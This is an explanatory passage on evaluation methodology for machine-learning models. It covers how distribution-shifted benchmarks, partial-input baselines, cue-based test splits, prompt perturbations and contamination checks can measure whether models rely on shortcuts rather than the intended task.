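Whether a shifted dataset reveals a shortcut also depends on the training data. In ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, researchers add colour so that it predicts the label to a chosen degree. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) uses three versions, +90%, +80% and −90%, where the minus sign means that the relation between colour and label is reversed. Standard methods had high accuracy on the first two and poor accuracy on the third. Adding a +70% version did not change this much, but adding a −80% version brought the worst accuracy close to the typical accuracy. The −90% version is a less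 severe test when the data include another version with the reversed relation.

### What accuracy on the line suggests

A researcher who doesn't know the cue can't measure $q$, so Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues look at a pattern across models. Each model is a point on a graph, with ID accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other. On many benchmarks the points lie close to a rising straight line, so models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy. This pattern is called accuracy on the line. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports it for a wide range of models on image tasks, including variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs.

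Researchers usually rescale the accuracies before drawing the line. With $\Phi^{-1}$ as the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, the pattern holds if there is a slope $c$ and a small number $\epsilon$ such that

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{ID}(f)) - c \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{OOD}(f))\right| \le \epsilon$$

for every model $f$. The rescaling stretches the ends of the scale. A rise from 84% to 97.7% then counts for as much as one from 50% to 84%.

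If using a cue raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy, differences in how much models use it work against accuracy on the line, the pattern in which models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that the pattern disappears when these conditions hold. A benchmark that still shows the pattern therefore fails to meet the conditions, and most of the leading OOD datasets the researchers examined still showed it. They recommend looking for datasets in which an outside event, such as a pandemic, has changed the correlations.

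One of the inference's two weak points is that the line depends on which models a researcher plots. Suppose ten models all rely on a shortcut as heavily as M does and differ only in general ability. If $q$ falls from 0.80 to 0.20, every model loses 21 points and the unscaled scores lie exactly on a line, even though the shortcut now fails on most items. The plot looks orderly because no model in it avoids the shortcut. A researcher using the pattern as a check needs models that differ in how much they rely on cues, and should also look at how far the line lies below the ID scores.

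A missing line also doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Stanford HAI describes benchmarks without accuracy on the line as well specified, but the result as stated is only that the line is missing when the conditions hold. A bad answer key or an unfamiliar format could also scatter the points.

The ten QA models illustrate both problems. On the scores that Štefánik and colleagues report, tau between the SQuAD and TriviaQA rankings is about 0.76, so the order of models on TriviaQA comes fairly close to following the line. TriviaQA was also the dataset whose ranking best matched shortcut reliance. Tau between the SQuAD and NaturalQuestions rankings is only about 0.13, and both ID accuracy and shortcut reliance are almost useless for predicting a model's rank on NaturalQuestions. Someone who chose between the two datasets only by the absence of a line would therefore have picked NaturalQuestions,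 the one that reveals less about shortcuts. The likely reason is that the better of these ten models also relied less on the known shortcuts. None of them gained its ID accuracy at the expense of robustness, which is the case the argument is about.

### If better models are also more robust

Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion from accuracy on the line, the pattern in which models that do better on the ID test nearly always do better on other datasets. They argue that shortcuts that help on the ID test and hurt elsewhere must therefore be rare, and that the best way to make a model robust is to make it better at the task.

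There is evidence for this in question answering. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) reports that in many cases in-distribution performance alone determines out-of-distribution performance. Training methods meant to improve robustness had no significant effect. Štefánik and colleagues' results also lend some support, since a model's plain SQuAD score was a fairly good guide to how much it relied on shortcuts.

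This may be all a developer needs for the deployment claim. An insurer whose letters resemble the OOD test in the relevant ways can choose the model with the best ID score and expect it to do well. But the OOD datasets in this study of question answering include NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA and NaturalQuestions, from which models learn some of the same shortcuts as they do from SQuAD. A shared bias would itself produce a line, because a model that gained ID accuracy from the bias would also gain OOD accuracy from it.

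Models with equal ID accuracy may also differ in robustness. The BERT models in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* had similar MNLI scores but differed widely on pairs that break the word-overlap rule. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report that *ID and OOD performance are sometimes inversely correlated on real-world datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used a more diverse set of models and found some real datasets where ID and OOD performance did not have a strong positive correlation.

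We can use the line more carefully by checking which models lie above it. In a study of image classifiers, Taori and colleagues (2020) introduced the term effective robustness for the amount by which a model's OOD accuracy exceeds what the line predicts from its ID accuracy. This separates robustness from general ability. It also accounts for an OOD dataset being harder for every model, since the whole line then moves down.

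Suppose the line comes from models that rely on the shortcut as much as M does but differ in ability. As $q$ falls from 0.80 to 0.75, each loses 1.75 points of accuracy, so the line predicts an OOD accuracy of 83.25% for N, whose ID accuracy is 85%. N scores 85% on the OOD test, so its effective robustness is 1.75 points (ignoring the rescaling), while M's is zero. The measure ranks N above M even though M has the higher OOD score.

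But the 1.75 points are just the change in $q$ times the difference in reliance. If $q$ is the same in both datasets, M and N both have an effective robustness of zero. So effective robustness makes better use of a small change in the cue, but it can't reveal reliance on a cue that doesn't change.

The performance gap between an in-distribution test and a shifted one is also hard to interpret for models that answer from a prompt. Awadalla and colleagues found that question-answering models prompted with few or no examples were more robust to distribution shifts than fully fine-tuned ones. The prompted models may rely less on SQuAD's biases, since they did not train on SQuAD in the same way. But for the same reason, SQuAD is not an in-distribution test for them in the usual sense, and a small gap between SQuAD and another dataset could mean that both are about equally unfamiliar.

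### Does the average hide groups of items?

An OOD dataset with a clear line may still contain many items on which the relation is reversed. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues look for such items with a method called OODSelect, which works as follows:

1. Train many different models on the ID data and record the accuracy of each on the ID test.
2. Run all of them on the OOD dataset and record which items each model gets right.
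3. Choose a subset size $S$, and search for the $S$ items on which higher ID accuracy goes most strongly with lower OOD accuracy.
4. Compute the correlation on those items again, with models that played no part in the search.

Trying every subset would take far too long. In the third step the method instead gives each of the $d$ OOD items a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

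$$\text{corr}(\text{acc}_{ID}, \text{acc}^{s}_{OOD}) + \lambda\,(S - \lVert s \rVert_1)^2.$$

Here $s$ is the list of weights, $\text{acc}^{s}_{OOD}$ is each model's accuracy on the weighted items, and $\lVert s \rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights. The second term, scaled by $\lambda$, penalises differences between that sum and $S$. The search changes only which OOD items count, so the models and their ID scores stay the same.

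Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues call a correlation negative if it is below −0.3. The largest such subset varied greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Models | OOD items | Largest subset with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | any finding or none | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments | toxic comment or not | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| VLCS | objects in photographs | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
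| PACS | objects in different styles | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

CivilComments, a set of public comments from news sites, is the only text dataset they studied. Its OOD comments differ from the training comments in the groups of people they mention, for instance by gender, religion or race. The 710 models range from BERT to GPT-2. On almost half of the OOD comments, the models that did better on the ID test tended to do worse.

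For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole OOD set and −0.60 in the subset of 55,000. The overall correlation can be positive even when the correlation in a large subset is strongly negative. Suppose model A has a higher ID score than model B, and does 2 points worse than B on 77% of the OOD items but 20 points better on the other 23%. A is then about 3 points ahead overall, because its large lead on the smaller group outweighs its small deficit on the rest.

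A search through thousands of items can find an unusual subset by chance, so the result needs controls. Randomly selected subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full dataset. Subsets of the items that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect was not just finding the hardest items. The negative correlation also appeared in held-out models, so it was not specific to the models used in the search. For the X-rays, it persisted when the held-out models came from different architecture families, although its strength changed. Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to a few extreme models, led to the same conclusion.

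A further comparison used the OOD images furthest from the training images, as measured by CLIP, a model that represents images as points in space. These images often gave positive correlations and never the weak and negative ones found with OODSelect. How different an item looks from the training data is evidently a poor guide to whether a shortcut fails on it.

Together, these controls show that the subsets reflect a real pattern in how models trained on the same data behave, but they do not show that a shortcut causes it. Wrong labels could have the same effect, because a more accurate model scores lower on mislabelled items. In a task with two classes, a model that is right on 90% of correctly labelled comments will agree with about 10% of wrong labels, and a model that is right on 95% will agree with only about 5%.

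The control with the most misclassified items does not rule out this explanation. Those items could include both hard ones, on which better models do better, and mislabelled ones, on which they do worse, leaving the overall correlation close to zero. A minority of mislabelled X-rays can also produce a negative correlation across a large subset if the models hardly differ on the other items. The explanation therefore does not require most of the X-rays to have wrong labels, which would be hard to believe.

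Different labelling rules would also produce such subsets. If SICK uses a narrower definition of contradiction than MNLI, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suspect, the models that learned MNLI's definition best will lose the most points on pairs whose label depends on which definition is used. OODSelect would pick out those pairs even if no model used a shortcut.

To attribute a subset to a shortcut, researchers have to name the cue and test it separately. The X-ray subset differs from the full OOD set in patients' sex and race, the presence of support devices, and the frequency of certain conditions of the lining of the lung. Researchers could now test whether models use any of these as a cue. For three of the other image datasets, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues had AI models describe what set the selected pictures apart. The models gave suggestions such as "motion blur" and "extreme weather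 conditions", but the method did not give consistent results. For CivilComments, the large subset is a reason to look for a cue but does not identify one.

The preprint says the positive correlation on OOD benchmarks "is often" a result of averaging over different kinds of items, while the published version's abstract says it "can be". The second wording fits the evidence better because the PACS subset was so small.

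These subsets don't transfer easily to models with other training data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested models that handle images and text on five of the image tasks without training them on the ID data. The correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected items was positive every time, from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against reading this as robustness. The ID data and the selected items may both be unfamiliar to these models, or both may have been in their training data, since many of the datasets are public. OODSelect finds items that models trained on particular ID data get wrong more often as they improve on that data. A language model trained on most of the web may have learned different cues, so the comments that mislead BERT and GPT-2 after training on CivilComments may be no harder for it than the rest.

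## Measuring reliance on a known shortcut

A developer who suspects that models rely on a particular cue can test for this directly, without inferring it from the rankings of many models. They can start by hiding part of each item in the dataset and measuring how many items a model still solves. Success on these partial items shows only that the dataset contains a usable cue. To find out whether a given model uses it, the developer has to compare the model's accuracy on items where the shortcut works with its accuracy on items where it doesn't.

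### What a model can solve from part of an item

A partial-input baseline is a model that receives only part of each item. For natural language inference, this is usually a classifier that receives sentence B but not sentence A. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a recent version built on ELECTRA, a pretrained model. ELECTRA turns sentence B into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns that list into a probability for each of the three labels. If the labels depended only on how the two sentences relate, this classifier could do no better than always choosing the most common label.

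In practice, a classifier given only sentence B often does much better than always guessing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues tested one that uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, compared with 34.3% for guessing the most common label, and 53.9% of MNLI, compared with 35.4%. No single word explains much of this. Of the five words most closely tied to contradiction in MNLI, none occurs in more than 7.6% of the contradictions. The classifier combines many weak cues, and a developer who checked only for *not* would miss most of them.

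In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a model on ten datasets, giving it only the hypothesis from each sentence pair. On one dataset, which other researchers had converted automatically from a different language task, it scored 86.6%, while the best published model given both sentences had scored 80.6%. On four others, including SICK, it did no better than always guessing the most common label.

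A score equal to that baseline doesn't show that a dataset is free of cues. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation and word overlap strongly predicted the labels in SICK. A classifier that sees only sentence B can't use word overlap, which requires both sentences, and it may have failed to learn the negation cue from SICK's 10,000 pairs.

For multiple-choice tests, the usual partial-input baseline is a model that sees the answer options without the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right option from the options alone. Some of its correct answers are lucky guesses. If the model can solve a share $s$ of the items and guesses among $k$ options on the rest, its accuracy is $s + (1-s)/k$. Solving for $s$ gives the estimates in the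 last column.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only, fine-tuned | Estimated share solved ($s$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |

MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong ones. The extra options made a lucky guess less likely but apparently made the right option easier to recognise. Cleaning HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, also had mixed results. Models prompted with only the options do worse on the cleaned subset, GoldenSwag, than on HellaSwag. But when Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the options, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

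Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the answer options alone, so a low prompted score doesn't mean that the cues are absent. But the fine-tuned model learned its cues from items in the same benchmark. A model that has never trained on such items may not know the cues, so its prompted score is probably the better guide to how much it relies on them.

Current large models do well from the answer options alone, even when they are only prompted. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models just the options from three benchmarks. All scored well above chance, and OpenAI's GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a test of grade-school science whose questions mostly have four options. In their written reasoning, the models often guessed the missing question and then answered it, which suggests one way they beat chance.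 When they did this on ARC, the guessed question matched the real one in 83% of cases where they picked the right option, and in 9% where they picked a wrong one. However, written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and the models may have seen some of the questions in training.

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, think that guessing the missing question from the answer options is less of a problem than relying on other cues in them. Given the options soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine, for example, a model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or because the list suggests a question about recycling. They count an item as having a shortcut only if three leading models together find the answer without the question and the question they reconstruct is not the real one. On TruthfulQA, this rule reduced the share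 of items counted as having a shortcut from 83% to 6%. The 6% is rough because the AI judge that compares the questions agreed with human labels on 82% of a validation sample, while a judge that called every item clean would have agreed on 64%.

Reconstructing a question from its options takes knowledge, but it is still a shortcut, meaning a rule that fails on some valid items. Suppose the same four options come with the question "Which of these should a garage never pour into a river?" A model that answers the recycling question it reconstructed will get this wrong. So 83% is the better estimate of the share of items a model can solve while ignoring the question, and 6% is the better estimate of the share whose options reveal the answer through a superficial pattern.

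### Whether the model uses the cue

A model that can answer from the options alone may still use the question when it has one. Comparing its scores with and without the question gives an upper limit on how much of its score the options could explain. If a model gets 90% with the question and 56% without it, at least 34 points depend on the question, but the other 56 may or may not. On SuperGPQA, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger found that GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command-R scored about the same with and without the question when they answered immediately, so the options could explain their whole score. The gap widened noticeably when the models reasoned first.

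Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, paired questions that share the same two options but have different right answers, so a model that ignores the question scores 50%. They ranked 12 models on the original data and on 820 of these questions. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten, and they concluded that the original ranking did not mainly reflect an ability to exploit the options. This is a good argument about the ranking, but the ranking would also have stayed the same if all 12 models had relied on the options equally.

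In BenchMarker, ten models given the full items averaged 60% on the TruthfulQA questions flagged as having shortcuts and 78% on the others. Models that followed the cue in the options should have done especially well on the flagged questions, so the lower score hints that these models did not rely on it. But only about 6% of the items were flagged, and they may be harder in other ways.

There is also evidence that models use the options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Large models did significantly better when they could reason after seeing the options than when they wrote a free answer, because they exploited information in the options. When models could reason only before seeing the options, multiple choice remained a good proxy for their performance in use. Some of this exploitation is reasonable on a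 test. For example, substituting each option into an equation works on every valid multiple-choice item of that kind. But exploiting options doesn't help an insurer whose letters come without them, so it matters for the deployment claim even if we don't call it a shortcut.

Partial-input baselines can also split a test set. Gururangan and colleagues labelled items easy if their word-counting classifier got them right, and hard otherwise. The best of the three full models they tested got 93.4% of SNLI's easy items right and 72.7% of its hard ones. This suggests that the model relied on cues in sentence B, but that reliance may not explain the whole 20.7-point difference, because mislabelled and truly difficult pairs also tend to be among the hard items.

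### Splitting a test set by one cue

Mikula and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a procedure for one named cue:

1. Write a heuristic, a small program that gives each test item a number for the cue.
2. Choose a threshold, and split the items into those at or below it and those above it.
3. Draw 800 items at random from one part, record the model's accuracy on them, and repeat this 100 times. Do the same for the other part.
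4. For each part, find the range that contains the middle 95% of the 100 accuracies.
5. Measure the gap between the nearest ends of the two ranges. If the ranges overlap, the result is zero.
6. Try other thresholds and keep the one that gives the largest gap.

With $E^{\downarrow}$ and $E^{\uparrow}$ as the lower and upper ends of a range, the result is

$$\max(0,\; E_1^{\downarrow} - E_2^{\uparrow},\; E_2^{\downarrow} - E_1^{\uparrow}).$$

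Mikula and colleagues call this prediction bias. It is a cautious estimate of the model's shortcut reliance, $a - b$.

Most of the heuristics are simple. For word distance, the program counts the words between the answer and the nearest word from the question, and the best threshold on SQuAD was 7. For word overlap, it counts the different words that the question and passage share, with a threshold of 3. Another heuristic counts the names in the passage that match the type the question asks for, such as people if the question begins with *who*. Its threshold was 0, so one matching name was enough to put an item above it.

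Small choices in the program can change the result. In the passage "Work on the Corrin bridge began in 1928, and the first cars drove across in 1932", the answer to "When did the Corrin bridge open?" is ten words from *bridge* but only five from the second *the*. If the program counts *the* as one of the question's words, it puts this item with those whose answer is near the question's words, even though the shortcut of picking the date nearest *Corrin bridge* gives the wrong answer, 1928. So it is worth reading a few dozen items from each part before trusting the split.

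Suppose a test set has 8,000 questions where the answer is near the question's words and 2,000 where it is far from them. The table shows invented results for a model, a human annotator and the same model after some retraining, with approximate ranges for samples of 800.

| | Near | Far | Plain difference | Prediction bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 88% (85.7–90.3) | 78% (75.1–80.9) | 10 | about 5 |
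| Annotator | 92% (90.1–93.9) | 90% (87.9–92.1) | 2 | 0 |
| Retrained model | 80% (77.2–82.8) | 78% (75.1–80.9) | 2 | 0 |

Questions with distant answers may be harder for everyone, so the annotator's results are included for comparison. People lose 2 points on these questions, so about 8 of the 10 points the model loses need another explanation. Mikula and colleagues could compare models with people because SQuAD's validation questions have answers from three annotators, whom they scored against one another. They used the smallest gap among the annotators as the human reference, which makes the models' excess look larger. Answer length was the only cue with a considerable human gap, and on that cue most models were comparable to people. The comparison is still imperfect because some questions are hard for a model for reasons that don't affect people, such as an unusual sentence structure.

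Retraining reduced the prediction bias to zero, but only because the model got worse on the near questions, with no improvement on the far ones. For this reason, Mikula and colleagues report accuracy on the worse half alongside the prediction bias, and anyone who claims to have reduced a model's reliance on a cue should do the same.

A result of zero also doesn't mean there is no difference. With samples of 800, a model that scores 88% on one and 84% on the other has overlapping ranges, so the result is zero despite a real 4-point gap. With samples of 200, even the 10-point gap in the table would come out as zero. Gaps are comparable only if they come from samples of the same size, and the plain difference should always appear beside them.

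Mikula and colleagues describe their measure as a lower bound, since another threshold might show a larger gap. This matters especially when they apply thresholds chosen for BERT-base to other models. But trying many thresholds on the same questions and keeping the largest gap pushes the result up, because some of that gap will be luck. It is safer to choose the threshold on half of the questions and measure the gap on the other half.

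They used the method to compare pretrained models after fine-tuning on SQuAD. The largest improvement came from increasing model size. RoBERTa-large averaged 1.2 points less prediction bias than RoBERTa-base.

### Cues in the prompt

When a model answers from a prompt, a developer can often change the cue without changing the question. Both test conditions then use the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the performance gap. This reduces the need for a human reference, unless changing the cue makes the text harder to read.

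Reliance on option order is easy to test by putting the right answer in each position in turn and comparing the accuracies. A model might get 90% when the right answer comes first and 78% when it comes last, a 12-point difference due to position. A preference for the first option inflates a benchmark score only if the right answer comes first more often than chance. If right answers are spread evenly, the preference doesn't raise the score on average, but it still causes mistakes.

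*Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) cites several studies that found language models very sensitive to the order of options, and one that found them very sensitive to a space at the end of the question. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the answers of 189 models to 31,554 questions to estimate each model's preference for certain positions separately from its ability. Their method predicted unseen answers better than standard methods that record only whether each answer was right. It also models other habits, such as what a model does on questions that are too hard for it, so the improvement doesn't measure how many points models lose because of option order.

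Changing what the options contain can also change which models do best. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) replaces the right option with "None of the above", making that the right answer. Models' scores on these questions correlated at 0.869 with their original scores. When the paper instead added "All of the above" as a fifth option, the correlation was 0.990. A model that relies on recognizing a familiar answer may do worse when that answer is missing, but a correlation doesn't show how far the scores fell.

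To test the effect of prompt wording, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, changed the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways that should not affect the answer. They added typos or spaces within words, padded the prompt with characters such as quotation marks, inserted text such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. Human annotators and an AI judge found that 99.8% of the cases they checked kept all the crucial information. The table gives the drop in accuracy under the worst change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

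| Model | Typos and spacing (%) | Padding (%) | Added text (%) | Paraphrase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, so the typical drop is smaller. Padding, which adds no difficulty for a human reader, greatly lowered the small Llama model's performance but hardly affected the two commercial models. Typos lowered the performance of all four models by between 6 and 10%. GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning. Paraphrases written by a language model may also use more standard wording, which would make them easier for other models.

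Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each worded ten ways. It is always right on 80, always wrong on 10, and right half the time on the other 10. Its accuracy is 85%, and the variance of its right and wrong answers is $0.85 \times 0.15 = 0.1275$. Only the answers to the last 10 questions vary with the wording, and they contribute $0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.025$, or about 20% of the total. For some real models the share reached one half. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so this share includes chance differences that would have appeared even with identical wording.

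This kind of sensitivity isn't quite reliance on a shortcut, since a typo doesn't point to any particular answer. It mainly matters for the deployment claim, because the insurer's customers make typos. It also matters when a developer compares models, because a single change altered their ranking in 63% of cases.

Larger models' scores usually fell less in these tests, but size may not help with every cue. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested six types of shortcut and found that larger models were more likely to use them when answering from a prompt. Those models are now old, so it is better to measure reliance for each new model than to assume that size helps or hurts.

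A user's stated opinion is a cue that points to an answer. To measure how much a model relies on it, a developer can ask each question three times: once with no opinion, once after "I think the answer is" followed by the right option, and once after the same phrase followed by a wrong option. The questions should have answers that don't depend on the user, since it is sensible to believe people about their own preferences.

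Suppose a model's accuracy is 84% when the user states no opinion, 95% when the user states a correct one and 69% when the user states a wrong one. Its reliance on the user's opinion is the gap between the last two, 26 points. An ordinary benchmark contains no opinions, so it would show only the 84%. If users always state an opinion and are right in 80% of cases, the model's accuracy in use is about 90%, above its benchmark score, but still 69% when the user is wrong.

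## Telling shortcuts from memorised test items

Splitting a test set by a cue shows how much a model relies on that cue, if the model was not trained on the test items. That is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the web. Its high score on a shifted dataset may come from a shortcut, from memorised test items and answers, or from using facts learned in training instead of the text that should supply the answer. The cause matters because new items of the same kind remove memorisation but not shortcuts. A developer who mistakes a shortcut for memorisation may pay for a new test set with the same fault.

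### What each explanation predicts

Removing the nouns from the invented pair about a committee's budget leaves "The approved the after a short" and "The did not approve the". If a model still labels the pair a contradiction, it may be relying on the word *not*, or it may recognise what remains of the pair from a copy of the dataset on the web. A researcher can test these explanations by making changes that should affect the model's answer under one but not the other.

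| Change to the test | Shortcut | Memorised items | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare damaged items found in the training data with the rest | No difference | Model does better on the found items | Little difference |
| Write new items in the same style | Score holds | Score falls | Score holds if the facts are familiar |
| Delete the words that carry the cue | Score falls | Score mostly holds | Score mostly holds |
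| Delete the passage but keep the question | Score holds if the cue is in the question | Score holds if the question identifies the item | Score holds |

Deleting the passage could give the same result under all three explanations, so researchers need to make several of these changes to tell the explanations apart. A model may also solve different items in different ways.

### Damaging the input on purpose

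Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation*, tested these predictions on eight large language models and some smaller fine-tuned ones. They deleted all the words of one class, such as nouns, or shuffled the words, or removed sentence A. Since guessing gets a third of three-label items right, they measured how much of a model's performance above chance survives:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{perturbed} - \text{chance}}{\text{clean} - \text{chance}}.$$

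RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI, scores 87.8% on intact items and 72.8% when the nouns are removed. Chance is 33.3%, so the percentage of its above-chance accuracy that remains is $R = 100 \cdot (72.8 - 33.3)/(87.8 - 33.3)$, or about 72.

A model may also fall back on one answer when its input is damaged. With nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives the same answer to 87% of MNLI items, and its raw accuracy would give an $R$ of only 22. To correct for this, the researchers subtract each answer's average score over all items from the score the model gives it on the current item, then pick the answer with the highest result. This raises DeepSeek's $R$ to 49. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 don't return these scores, so their uncorrected figures may be too low.

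When nouns were removed, the systems that answer directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI. They kept only 14–29% on ANLI, an NLI dataset whose creators asked people to write hypotheses that fool strong models. Model size made little difference on MNLI, where the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo 3, trained on the same data, kept 68% and 70%.

Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. The other models kept 1.6 to 5 times as much on MNLI as on ANLI. But one model tested on 400 items per task isn't enough to show that reasoning closes the gap between the two tasks.

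The contrast between MNLI and ANLI does not prove that MNLI's cues are responsible. ANLI items seem to depend more on particular facts, so the same damage to the text may remove more of the information anyone would need to answer. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted only numbers, the four open-weight models (which anyone can download) kept 96–98% of their original score on MNLI but 65–71% on ANLI.

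The contrast also disappears when sentence A is missing. The six models with corrected scores then kept 17–39% on MNLI and 15–37% on ANLI. This may be because much of ANLI comes from Wikipedia, so a large model might know whether sentence B is true without reading sentence A.

### Looking for the items in the training data

A contamination indicator is a measurement that should be higher if a model has seen the test items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used three. For the first, they hid a word in each item and had the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B guess it. The model recovered 43–70% of the hidden words in the sentence-pair tasks, but many of these words also appeared in the other sentence, so it could have copied them rather than remembered them. When the researchers hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the item, the model recovered 23–35%, and MNLI did not stand out from ANLI.

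The second indicator, Min-K%++, measures how predictable an item's least predictable words or parts of words are to the model. If even these are fairly predictable, the model may have been trained on the text. The first two rounds of ANLI showed the strongest signs of this for OLMo 3 32B, but not for Qwen3.8-27B.

The researchers searched the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for exact 13-word sequences from the test items. They found 72% and 71% of the premises in the first two rounds of ANLI, but only 21% of those in MNLI. If having seen the text protected a model from damage, performance should have held up better on ANLI than on MNLI, but it held up worse.

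They also compared two groups of items, those whose premises they had found and the rest, across four models, four datasets and five kinds of damage. Only 7 of the 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about 4. None of the indicators was linked to how much performance a model kept.

This is good evidence that training on the premise does not help much. It is weaker evidence about memorised items, because a Wikipedia passage contains neither the hypothesis nor the label. The search found too few hypotheses for a reliable comparison, and it would miss reworded copies. The training data for Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B are not public, so OLMo's data are only a rough guide to what those models were trained on.

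Other checks prompt the model to show what it remembers. For example, *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model can continue a research paper from its title and opening words, or fill in names missing from a passage. But a model may supply the correct name because it knows the subject, not because it memorised the passage.

Comparing models with different levels of contamination does little to isolate the effect of memorisation, because newer models tend to be more capable and have also had more chances to be trained on the test items. In *Reasoners or Translators* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro had an estimated contamination of about 90% on a tax-law dataset and answered 94.85% of questions correctly, while GPT-4.1 had about 30% and answered 85.66% correctly. Gemini 3 Pro's higher score could come from exposure to more of the items, from being a better model,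 or from both.

To test the shortcut explanation on MNLI, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis followed Gururangan and colleagues in splitting the items into easy and hard with a word-counting classifier that sees only sentence B. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones when nouns were removed, and 18.1 points less when sentence A was removed. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern. The difference reversed when only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes function words such as *not*.

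The commercial models were less consistent. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points *more* on easy items when nouns were missing, and Mistral Large 3 showed no difference. As the researchers acknowledge, these models may have memorised MNLI, and nobody outside the companies can search their training data to check.

### New items in the old style

If researchers use fresh items, written after a model's training data were collected, they don't have to guess whether the model has seen them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took sentences from Wikipedia articles created after 1 September 2026, and from its current-events pages after that date. Two models that they did not test, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses for these sentences in two styles. For the MNLI style, the two models followed MNLI's instructions and were given examples from it. For the cue-free style, their instructions ruled out the best-known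 cues, such as negation in contradictions.

Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers. The researchers kept a pair only if every label matched the intended one and nobody reported a problem. This left 368 pairs, of which 168 were MNLI-style, 148 were cue-free and 52 came from revisions of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | MNLI-style, no nouns ($R$) | Cue-free, no nouns ($R$) | MNLI-style, only nouns and verbs ($R$) | Cue-free, only nouns and verbs ($R$) |
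|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

When nouns were removed from the test items, all eight models, even Grok 4.7, kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). Memorisation can't explain this difference, since no model could have memorised either kind. When only nouns and verbs remained, all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items.

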